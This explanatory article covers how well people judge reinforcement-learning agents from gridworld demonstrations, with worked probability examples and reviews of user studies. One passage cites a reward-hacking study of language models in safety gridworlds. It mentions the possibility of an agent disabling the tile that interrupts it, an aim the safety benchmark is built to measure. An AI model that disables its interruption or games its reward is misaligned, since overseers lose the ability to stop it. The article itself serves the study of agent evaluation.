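# How well people judge reinforcement-learning agents from demonstrations in gridworlds

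## What makes one policy better than another, and how much of that can a viewer see?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Much of the research uses gridworlds, which are small environments of discrete cells where an agent moves one step at a time among goals, hazards and objects. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compare the grid to a chess board and explain that they use such an abstract setting because it keeps the learning problem simple and introduces few confounding factors.

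Researchers also use gridworlds to study how people judge agents. They show someone a demonstration, which is a recording of an agent acting, and ask how good the agent is. In a pairwise comparison, they show two demonstrations and ask which agent is better. Developers train AI systems on human answers like these, usually with no independent way to check them. In a gridworld, researchers can check the answers because they can work out which agent is better. Doing so requires some definitions, which can all be introduced with a small grid.

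### A grid with a goal and some lava

Consider a gridworld with three rows and four columns. The agent starts at S, the goal is at G, and L marks lava. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. It loses 1 point for every step, gains 10 for entering the goal and loses 10 for entering lava. Entering either one ends the episode. The lava can be in one of two places.

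```
Layout 1          Layout 2

.  .  .  .        .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .        .  L  L  .
S  L  L  G        S  .  .  G
```

This is a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns points to each step, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here, a state is the agent's cell and the positions of the lava and the goal. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the sum of rewards the agent collects over an episode. Many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the sums below leave it out, as Leike and colleagues do when they score their environments.

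In layout 1, the quickest safe route goes up, right three times and down. It takes five steps, so its return is 10 − 5 = 5. A more cautious route along the top row takes seven steps and has a return of 3.

Two further quantities describe the return expected from a point partway through an episode. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions. The state value is the return expected from a state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value is the return expected after taking a given action in a state and following the policy from then on. With the best possible play in layout 1, the start has a state value of 5 and the cell above it has a value of 6. At the start, moving up has a Q-value of 5, bumping into the left-hand wall has a Q-value of 4, and stepping right into the lava has a Q-value of −11. Compared with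 moving up, the bump loses 1 point and the step right loses 16. This kind of difference, called regret, comes up again later.

### Policy quality as the ground truth

On layout 1 the five-step route is better than the seven-step route, but the policy behind it may not be the better policy, because a policy has to cope with every layout it may face. Suppose the two layouts are equally likely. A "shortcut" policy always goes up, right three times and down, wherever the lava is. A "detour" policy always goes around by the top row.

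| Policy | Return on layout 1 | Return on layout 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | −12 | −3.5 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best possible | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The last column shows policy quality, which is a policy's expected return averaged over the starting layouts it may face. It is the sum of D(s₀) × V^π(s₀) over all starting states, where D(s₀) is the probability of starting state s₀ and V^π(s₀) is its value under policy π. Someone who watched both agents only on layout 1 would see the shortcut do better and misjudge the policies by 6.5 points.

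Trained agents can fail from starting states they did not see in training. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) used 5×5 grids with one lava cell and one goal, and treated the layouts as a distribution over starting states. After training on a thousand layouts with a standard learning algorithm, agents still entered lava on new ones, including agents that were perfect on their training layouts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists the starting distribution as a separate component, which can change while the rewards and the rules of movement stay the same. A different starting distribution can change how two policies rank.

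In a small gridworld a researcher can calculate policy quality instead of estimating it. The value of a state is an average, over the moves the policy might make and the places they might lead, of the immediate reward plus the value of the next state:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + V^π(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, T is the transition rule and r is the reward. States that end the episode have value 0. Layout 1 has nine cells from which the agent can move, so the formula gives nine linear equations in nine unknowns. A computer can solve them immediately if the policy is certain to finish eventually. Averaging the values of the starting states then gives the policy's quality with no sampling error.

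Knox and colleagues use a 10×10 delivery map on which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They score each policy by its mean return over all starting cells. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, average over a fixed set of 18 boards. Other gridworlds have too many layouts to list. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 10×10 board on which a new fifth of the tiles become lava in each episode, which allows more than 10²⁰ arrangements. Policies can still be scored there by simulating a sample of episodes, which takes little compute. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, ten thousand episodes give an estimate of the success rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Researchers who test physical robots can run far fewer trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your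 Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number between 10 and 60, and the true success rate stays unknown.

Once researchers know the quality of both policies, they can mark a viewer's answer right or wrong, but only for the chosen reward function and layouts. Solomon and colleagues give 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for each step. Lava does not end the episode, so an agent that crosses one lava cell to fetch a blue ball gains 1 point, minus the step penalties. A viewer who thinks lava kills the agent will underrate it, which is presumably one reason the experimenters taught participants the scoring and tested them on it.

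Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and ending in lava as an unacceptable one. One of their modified agents, which had an added classifier that blocked dangerous moves, ended in lava less often than the standard agent. But when trained on more than a hundred layouts, it also reached the goal less often. Which agent is better depends on how many timeouts are considered as bad as one death in lava.

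### How often a flawless viewer would be right

Even a viewer who never misreads the board, never loses concentration and knows exactly how each episode ended will sometimes pick the wrong agent, because a few episodes are a small sample of what a policy does. When an experiment finds that people choose correctly 60% of the time, some of the errors may come from their own misjudgments and some from the limited evidence they saw, whose effect can be calculated.

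Let policy A reach the goal on 95% of layouts and policy B on 80%. Count 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so that policy quality is just the success rate. Every episode gets its own randomly drawn layout, independently for A and B. The viewer watches one episode of each, picks the agent that succeeded, and guesses if the results are level. Three things can happen:

- A succeeds and B fails, with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The viewer is right.
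- A fails and B succeeds, with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The viewer is wrong.
- Both succeed (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76) or both fail (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), 0.77 in all. The viewer guesses and is right half the time.

A perfect observer who sees one episode from each of two clearly unequal agents has a 0.19 + 0.77/2 = 0.575 chance of answering correctly, only slightly better than a coin flip.

With ten episodes of each policy, the viewer compares the numbers of successes, which follow binomial distributions. A succeeds k times with probability C(10,k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to place k successes among ten episodes. The formula for B uses 0.80 and 0.20 instead of 0.95 and 0.05. A scores ten with probability 0.599, nine with probability 0.315 and eight with probability 0.075. B scores below ten, nine and eight with probabilities 0.893, 0.624 and 0.322. Multiplying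 each pair and adding the products, along with the small contributions from lower scores, gives a probability of 0.756 that A has more successes. The two tie with probability 0.174. Counting half the ties as correct, the viewer is right with probability 0.756 + 0.174/2 ≈ 0.843. The same steps work for other numbers of episodes.

| Episodes of each agent | A ahead | Level | B ahead | Flawless viewer right |
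|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 8.4% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 17.4% | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 89.6% | 6.7% | 3.7% | 93.0% |

The "B ahead" column rises before it falls. Going from one episode to five breaks many ties, some in favor of the worse policy, so the viewer is right more often but also misled more often. Snyder and colleagues similarly warn robot researchers that a new policy can look better than the old one after five trials and fall behind it after more.

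The figures above assume that the two agents are shown on separate layouts. Many experiments show both on the same layout, and the viewer's accuracy then depends on whether the agents tend to fail in the same places. Suppose B fails wherever A fails, and on a further 15% of layouts. A viewer who sees one episode of each is still right 57.5% of the time, because A alone succeeds 15% of the time and the viewer has to guess in the other 85%, which gives 0.15 + 0.85/2 = 0.575. Over ten shared layouts, however, the viewer is right about 90% of the time instead of 84%. B never succeeds where A fails, so the viewer has to guess only if all ten results are level, which has probability 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197. If the two agents never fail on the same layout, accuracy drops slightly, to about 83%. Most gridworlds are probably closer to the first case, since a layout with the goal behind lava is hard for any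 agent.

Researchers also compare machines by testing them on the same items. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, runs both versions of a robot's controller on each test scene, and only the scenes on which they disagree count towards the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that shows why this can take fewer trials. If p and q are the success rates and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results, the variance of the difference on one shared item is p(1−p) + q(1−q) − 2ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)), which falls as the correlation rises. For A and B, the variance is 0.2075 if their results are independent and 0.1275 if B fails wherever A does. By the usual research standard (5% false alarms, 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling A from B takes about 73 episodes of each if their results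 are independent, but about 45 shared layouts if B fails wherever A does. Kotawala found that testing language models on the same questions cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models.

Choosing layouts deliberately changes the calculation more. If the agents' results are independent, exactly one agent succeeds on 23% of layouts: A on 19% and B on 4%. A viewer who sees both agents on a single layout drawn from that group correctly picks A 83% of the time, about as often as after ten random episodes of each. However, the clips no longer show how often either agent fails, and one badly chosen layout makes B look better.

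### Judging an episode and judging a policy

The flawless viewer used only success and failure, although a gridworld shows more than that. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which also studied robots, finds that graded scores for partial progress separate policies that success rates from the same trials could not. Letting the viewer compare returns, including step costs, can sometimes make the viewer's judgments much worse, even though it seems a natural way to use the extra information.

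Suppose A behaves like the detour policy and returns 3 when it succeeds, while B behaves like the shortcut and returns 5. Any failure returns −12. A's quality is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 12 = 2.25, and B's is 0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 12 = 1.6, so A is still the better policy. A viewer who sees one episode of each and picks the higher return will choose B whenever both succeed, and is right only 19.5% of the time. With ten episodes of each, comparing total returns is right almost exactly half the time. Reaching 84% takes about 135 episodes of each. The viewer makes these mistakes despite judging every episode correctly, because B's usual episode is better than A's and the rare failures that make A the better policy are mostly missing from the clips.

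Judging a policy means estimating how well it would do on average, over layouts the viewer has mostly not seen, while judging an episode only means saying how well things went once. Solomon and colleagues score their participants both on the board where the participant had corrected the agent and on the average over 18 boards. In the group whose agents adopted every update automatically, 74% of updates improved performance on the first measure and 65% on the second. So at least 9% of updates made the agent better on the participant's board but no better on average.

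Even when the layout stays fixed, chance can make a good policy end badly or a bad one end well. One environment from Leike and colleagues has a corridor with a tile that halts the agent half the time. The same policy on the same board can reach the goal in one recording and stand still until time runs out in another. Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, which can be a bad purchase and still pay out.

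In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models, rather than agents trained on the grid, into text versions of the same environments. Two episodes from the lava world would mislead almost anyone who saw only one of them. In one, GPT-5-mini walks neatly round the lava to the goal. In the other, it moves up while still underneath a lava tile, having reasoned that it was level with the gap. Its average score in the lava world was about −34, compared with a best possible score of around 40.

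A good average can also mislead. In the corridor environment, a version of Qwen3 earned a nearly perfect safety score because it never tried to disable the tile that halts it. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. The score is correct for that board, but if the tile lay off the route, the same belief would presumably lead the agent to make a detour to it and be switched off. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruption.

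## How are people asked to judge agents in a gridworld?

In most of these experiments, the researcher builds agents of known quality, teaches people the rules, shows them some behavior, collects their answers, then drops some participants and scores the rest. Solomon and colleagues did all of this in a single study, so it is the main example here. The researcher's choices at every step can change the measured accuracy even if the participants' judgment stays the same.

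### Making the agents

Solomon and colleagues trained six policies, each with different point values for balls, lava and steps, then scored all six using the point values that participants had learned. For example, an agent trained with only a mild penalty for lava will cross it more readily than the participants' scoring justifies. Other researchers start with a good agent and degrade it. The method determines what sort of fault people have to spot. Agents trained on different rewards have different habits, and a viewer may recognize a habit like collecting red balls from one clip, whereas an agent that fails only on unusual boards will look fine in most clips.

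Participants in this study also influenced which agents they compared. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the current agent on a fixed board and corrected any action they disagreed with. The program then searched a set of similar policies for the one that agreed with the most corrections so far, and offered it as an update. This resembles real teaching and requires no retraining, but participants compared different pairs of agents. Someone who turns down a bad update keeps a better agent, so the next update has less room to improve on it. Researchers who fix the pairs in advance avoid this problem, but they cannot study how people judge the results of their own feedback.

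### Teaching the rules and checking that people learned them

Solomon and colleagues gave participants a short tutorial and a quiz, then had them play three practice episodes. Knox and colleagues expressed rewards as dollars and let participants drive a delivery van themselves. Teaching participants the rewards lets researchers call an answer wrong, because someone who hasn't learned them may just value things differently.

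Some researchers withhold part of the reward function from participants. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants were told which features affected a robot's score, but had to work out how much each one was worth by watching the robot. A participant who answered wrong could have misread the robot's priorities or failed to apply them to a new situation. In the study in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants were given a color-coded reward function for a gridworld task but invented their own for a driving task, so a good driving policy for one participant could be a bad one for another.

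A comprehension check is useful only if people who have not understood are likely to fail it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested people on agents that play the arcade game Ms. Pacman. Participants could continue if they got at least one of two opening questions right. If each question had four options, someone who guessed would pass 44% of the time.

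Knox and colleagues put their test after the judging and made it harder. One question asks whether driving into a roadblock is ever a good choice, and the correct answer is yes. Testing people afterwards avoids hinting at what to look for while they judge, but they may be tired by then, and the researcher can no longer re-teach those who fail.

### Showing the behavior

The researcher has to choose the layouts, the length of the clips and how to arrange the clips. Solomon and colleagues played the old and updated policies side by side, and told participants beforehand that updates can make an agent worse. Participants knew which agent was the updated one, which is realistic but lets them answer from a general belief that updates help, without looking closely at either clip.

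Hiding the labels removes that cue, but people may still favor one side of the screen. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips from the delivery map and randomized the order within each pair, so a habit of choosing the left-hand clip adds noise to the results but does not favor either kind of behavior.

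### Choosing what to ask

A choice between two agents is the easiest answer to mark, because the researcher knows which one is better. It does not show how much better the participant thinks the chosen agent is. Ranking several agents at once gives more comparisons per answer but has the same limitation.

The researcher also has to decide whether people may decline to choose. Knox and colleagues offered "same" and "can't tell" alongside "left" and "right", and excluded the "can't tell" answers from their analysis. Excluding them can raise people's scores considerably. Someone who knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40 will get about 80 right, but will score 100% if they answer "can't tell" to those 40 and the researcher discards those answers. The effect can also differ between groups. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, three groups each judged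 500 pairs, and the researchers discarded 27 answers from the untrained group but only 3 and 9 from the two groups that had learned a specific rule for comparing clips.

A numerical rating shows how good a person thinks an agent is, but people use the scale differently. In the teaching study in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, participants saw the policy an agent had learned from them and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the policy they had intended. Such ratings have no correct answer, so researchers can only check whether better agents tend to get higher ones. People rating an agent they taught may also be partly rating their own teaching.

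Solomon and colleagues asked people to rate the final agent compared with themselves, from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"). The average ratings were below the midpoint of 4, so people generally thought they were better at the game than the agent. They may well have been right, because the researchers had deliberately made the agents' mistakes easy to notice.

The same participants then chose whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus of up to £1 that depended on the score. The stake gives people a reason to think, and the decision is closer to the one a user of a real system faces. But it depends on how people judge their own ability as well as the agent's. A strong player should choose to play even after judging a decent agent perfectly, and some people may just enjoy playing. A researcher needs to know how well a participant plays to mark their decision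 right or wrong.

### Objective measures

Ratings of confidence, satisfaction or understanding are subjective measures because they record what people believe about their own grasp of the agent. Objective measures record something the researcher can check, such as a score or whether an answer is correct. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers who test explanations of agents rely too much on subjective measures. They propose objective ones and illustrate them with a grid where soldiers protect farmers from skeletons and the agent controls one soldier.

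| Measure | What the participant does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the soldier's next move | Can be easy to guess, and explains little about a long episode |
| Goal | Picks the soldier's overall aim from a list | Needs a separately trained agent for each aim |
| Sub-goal | Picks its aim for the next few moves, such as crossing a bridge | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
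| Counterfactual | Identifies a change to the board that would change the soldier's action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Task completion | Works with the soldier and earns a joint score | A team can score well without any explanation |
| Conflict | Works with the soldier while the researcher counts clashes | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Does any of the above against a clock | Very noisy |

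Gyevnar and Towers would keep the subjective questions as well, to see whether people's beliefs match their performance. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do without one.

None of these measures has participants directly judge how good an agent is. Prediction tests whether people understand what an agent does, which helps in judging its quality. But a participant could predict every move of an agent that always walks into lava, and name its goal correctly. People can also see that one agent is better than another without being able to predict either.

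Prediction scores also depend heavily on which moments the researcher picks. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game, which was not a gridworld, and predicted at each of 14 points which of four quadrants it would attack. Afterwards, some saw maps of what had influenced the agent, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected, and others saw both or neither.

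On four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the people who were given no explanations were right. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The same people could have scored much higher or lower if they had been asked about different decisions.

Results also depended on the type of question. People who saw both explanations described the agent's strategy better at the end than people who saw neither. But at three of the decision points, the group that saw both made the worst predictions, and the group that saw neither made the best.

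### Naming the agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents on the same game, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose its goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants answered four questions for each of four types of explanation and said how confident they were in each answer.

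The results below combine the paper's two highest levels of confidence. The last column shows participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well each type of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 36.7% | 3.01 |
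| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 27.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced it | 22.5% | 23.9% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped with every goal. Each explanation had four questions, and about 5 in 100 people would get three or more right by guessing. For the video, 44 people did, compared with 9, 8 and 5 for the other three explanations. The video was also the only explanation that showed recorded behavior, which somewhat supports asking people to judge agents from demonstrations, although nearly half the answers were still wrong.

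Participants gave 1,600 answers. They were confident or very confident in 859 of them, but only 38% of those were correct, compared with 29% of the answers they were unconfident about. Some of this difference arises because people were more often confident about the videos, which were more helpful. Of the 48 "very confident" answers based on the sentence describing the next action, only 21% were correct. People also said they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, though they did little better than chance when judging from the sentences.

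The scores for individual goals also need careful interpretation. The reward forecast scored much higher for losing a life (50.5%) than for the other goals, probably because only that goal had negative rewards. Participants could identify it by looking for a minus sign. The "correct" goal is the one the researchers trained the agent to pursue, but the agent's play may not always reflect that goal. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly.

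### Leaving people out

Online participants are often inattentive, so researchers exclude some of them, though the share varies widely between studies. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study of people teaching a robot, excluded relatively few.

| Study | Took part | Removed | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* | 106 | 5 (5%) | Took over 100 minutes |
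| Solomon and colleagues | 308 | 28 (9%) | Gave no relevant corrections, or failed an attention check |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training experiment | 49 | 19 (39%) | Low test score, or preferred a crash |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, question-wording experiment | 60 | 33 (55%) | Low test score, or preferred a crash |
| Knox and colleagues | 143 | 93 (65%) | Low test score, or preferred a crash |

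Removing participants who score poorly raises measured accuracy even when everyone is equally skilled. Suppose every participant has a 70% chance of getting each of ten questions right. Dropping everyone with fewer than seven correct answers removes 35% of participants, and the rest average 79% because they were luckier.

Knox and colleagues first removed 58 people for low test scores, having set the pass mark by looking at a histogram of the scores. They then removed 35 of the remaining 85 because they had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it does not. They took such a choice as a sign of inattention or poor understanding, and often it must have been, but a rule that allows no mistakes also removes people who understand the task and slip once. Someone who sees ten such pairs and presses the wrong key one time in twenty has a 40% chance of being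 removed. This filtering is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find a formula that describes the preferences of people who understand the task, but the remaining data cannot show how often people in general prefer a crash.

Exclusions can also distort a comparison between groups. In their training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from a group taught to work out the best final score still possible after each clip. The numbers are small, but the training may have helped people understand the game and pass the later test. If so, the experiment compared nearly everyone in the trained group with only those untrained people who understood the game well enough to pass, which would make the training look less useful than it was. For another experiment in the same paper, the researchers lost the excluded data, so no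 one can check how the exclusions affected its results.

Excluding participants by time, as the robot-teaching study did, is safer because it doesn't depend on their answers, but it can still affect the results. Towers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.325 between participants' total time and their accuracy, so removing the fastest would probably have raised the average accuracy a little.

### Scoring the answers

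The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers, which researchers usually compare with chance (50% for two options, 25% for four). Chance is too low a standard when one answer is correct more often than the others. When Solomon and colleagues' agents took every update automatically, 65% of the updates helped on average, so someone who always answered "it improved" would have been right 65% of the time. This figure, the base rate, is the better comparison. It may have been different in the groups that could reject updates, because their choices affected which updates came next.

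Even beating the base rate does not show whether someone can tell good updates from bad ones or just leans towards the right answer. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Call it a hit when a person says "improved" about a real improvement, and a false alarm when they say it about an update that made the agent worse. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the two standard formulas:

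d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theory assumes that each update gives the viewer an impression of how much the agent improved. Impressions vary randomly, but are higher on average for real improvements than for other updates. The sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between these two averages. The viewer says "improved" whenever the impression passes a threshold, and the criterion, c, is that threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means a bias towards saying "improved".

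As an invented example, let Ana and Ben judge the same 200 updates, of which 130 were improvements and 70 made the agent worse.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Says "improved" about real improvements | 117 of 130 (90%) | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| Says "improved" about harmful updates | 42 of 70 (60%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 |
| c | −½ × (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77 | 0 |
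| Accuracy if half the updates were improvements | 65% | 70% |

Ana has the higher accuracy, but Ben is very slightly better at telling which updates are improvements. Ana does well because most updates are improvements and she usually answers that an update is one. If only half the updates were improvements, Ben would be more accurate.

Ana's bias is only slightly too strong. For a viewer with her sensitivity, the criterion that gives the most correct answers on this mix is ln(0.35/0.65)/1.03 ≈ −0.60. But she lets through twice as many harmful updates as Ben, so Ben is the better judge if those mistakes are serious.

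These formulas need more data than many gridworld studies collect from each person. Solomon and colleagues' participants judged five updates each. With so few answers, hit rates of 100% and false-alarm rates of 0% are common, and both have infinite z-scores. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, also a perception study, handles such cases by adding 0.5 to the relevant count. With only five answers, this correction largely determines the result, so it makes more sense to pool answers across people, although pooling hides differences between them.

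The same method works for side-by-side clips. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* applies it to a task in which people said whether something was moving left or right. For a pair of agents, a hit would be saying "right" when the right-hand agent is better. A criterion (c) other than 0 would show a preference for one side, but not its cause. The motion study treats its participants' bias as a difference in what they saw, not just in which answer they favored. By convention, researchers divide d′ by √2 for pairwise choices, because a pair gives the viewer two impressions to use.

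### Agreement between raters

Outside gridworlds there is often no correct answer to compare with, so researchers check whether different people give the same answer. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the raters agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The correction can be large. If two people each say "improved" 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of updates by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

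A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right. In the lava grid, the shortcut policy does better on layout 1, but the detour policy is better on average. If careful viewers watch both policies on layout 1 and judge by what they see, they will all choose the shortcut every time they are asked which policy is better overall. With the shortcut on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so their complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, but their accuracy is 0.

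Disagreement between people is more informative about their accuracy than agreement is. When two people give different answers to a question with two options, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of questions, their average accuracy can't be more than 85%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both people can give the same wrong answer.

Real participants share mistakes too, though less completely. With the influence maps in the Ms. Pacman study, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for instance, participants answered that it was trying to eat dots 37 times out of 100, and chose no other option more than 25 times. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, 77% of participants got one decision wrong, typically because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or was threatening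 a friend, but it attacked a different enemy. Many participants made the same mistake because their reasoning was sensible.

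## How large must the difference between agents be before people see it?

*How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of a microscope's resolution, the shortest distance at which two points on a specimen can still be told apart, to judging agents. Here, resolution is the smallest difference in quality at which a person can tell which of two agents is better. The paper defines it as a property of explanations, meaning displays that help people see why an agent acts as it does. The idea works equally well for any way of showing agents to people. A coarse method is enough to tell an expert from a beginner, but choosing between two good agents takes a finer one.

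### Six versions of one player

To measure how small a difference people can see, researchers need agents whose quality differs by known amounts. Dodge and colleagues made theirs by damaging a trained agent. Their agents play a larger version of tic-tac-toe on a 9×4 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game is not a gridworld, and an agent's results depend on its opponent.

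The original agent is a neural network that estimates the chances that playing in each square will lead to a win, a loss or a draw. It scores each square by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning, then picks one at random, strongly favoring the highest scores, so games between the same two agents differ. After 125,000 practice games, this agent beat a random player 98.2% of the time.

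The researchers then made copies of the network and, in each copy, added random noise to one layer's weights, the numbers learned in training. They call these copies mutants, after the software engineering practice of planting small bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Using six layers and four noise levels, they made 24 mutants and kept five, along with the original. To find the true order, they had every pair play 1,000 games.

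| Agent | Noise added | Tournament games won | Won against the next agent down | Participants who ranked it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 89.4% | 72.6% | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.1, layer 2 | 76.2% | 66.8% | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.1, layer 3 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 1, layer 5 | 40.3% | 59.2% | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 1, layer 4 | 29.5% | 90.9% | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | 1, layer 1 | 10.1% | – | 7 of 10 |

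The same amount of noise can do more damage in one layer than in another. The noise that produced agent 4 when added to layer 5 produced a player no better than random when added to layer 1. Researchers who use this method therefore have to measure each mutant's quality afterwards, which is easy in a gridworld.

### How ten people ranked the agents

Each participant had up to two hours to rank the six agents. They chose which agents played each other, stepped through the games move by move and thought aloud. They could also look at three charts of an agent's scores for the squares: one over time, one laid out on the board and one sorted from best to worst. After each game, participants wrote down what they had noticed and rated both agents from 1 to 5.

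Two participants ranked all six agents correctly, which a random guess has a 1 in 720 chance of doing. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the correct place, compared with 1 for guessing. The total distance between the agents' assigned and true ranks averaged 4 places, compared with 11.7 for a random order. Of the 31 misplacements across all participants, 23 were off by only one place. For example, two participants swapped the best two agents.

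People had the most trouble with agents 3 and 4. Dodge and colleagues take this as evidence that agents in the middle need finer-grained explanations. That may be right, but the middle of a ranking is harder anyway, because an agent there can be confused with a neighbor on either side. If someone's only mistake is to swap two neighbors, and all five neighboring pairs are equally likely to be swapped, each end agent is misplaced one time in five and every other agent two times in five. Participants also placed agent 1 correctly much more often than agent 3, even though the gap in tournament wins between agents 1 and 2 (13 percentage points) was about the same as between agents 3 and 4 (14 points).

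How easily people can see a gap also depends on the opponents. When agents 3 and 4 play each other, agent 3, the better one, wins only 53% of the time. Suppose someone instead watches each of them play one game against agent 5, picks the one with the better result, and guesses if the results are level. They will be right 66% of the time. If the opponent is agent 6, the same method is right only 46% of the time, because agent 4 beats agent 6 more often than agent 3 does. Agent 5 beats agent 6 more often than either of them, and five participants may have ranked agent 5 too high partly because they noticed this strength, which the overall order doesn't show.

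### Watching more games or studying the charts

Four participants watched many games quickly, with a median of 13 games at about three minutes each. Five others watched fewer games and spent longer on each. On average, the first group placed 4.25 agents correctly and the second group placed 2. Both perfect rankings came from the first group.

One of these two people saw 34 games. The weaker agent won about a quarter of them, and in one game the worst agent beat the best. This did not mislead the participant, who also saw the best agent beat the worst four times. Someone who watched fewer games ranked the best agent third after seeing it play only once, when it lost to agent 3. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so other differences between them could explain the results, though seeing more games would help even a flawless viewer.

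The people who watched many games often answered "nothing" when asked what in the charts had helped them. Others used the charts to find specific faults, such as an agent giving low scores to obvious defensive moves. One of the two people who ranked the agents perfectly put agent 3 above agent 4 because agent 3's decisions made sense in the charts. Everyone had access to the charts, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have ranked the agents from the games alone.

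Some mistakes had little to do with seeing a difference. One participant kept a list of winners but not losers, and later thought they hadn't yet watched agent 6, which had played in three of their seven games. The participant who had used the charts to separate agents 3 and 4 also drew a diagram of each agent's results and used it to decide which games to watch next.

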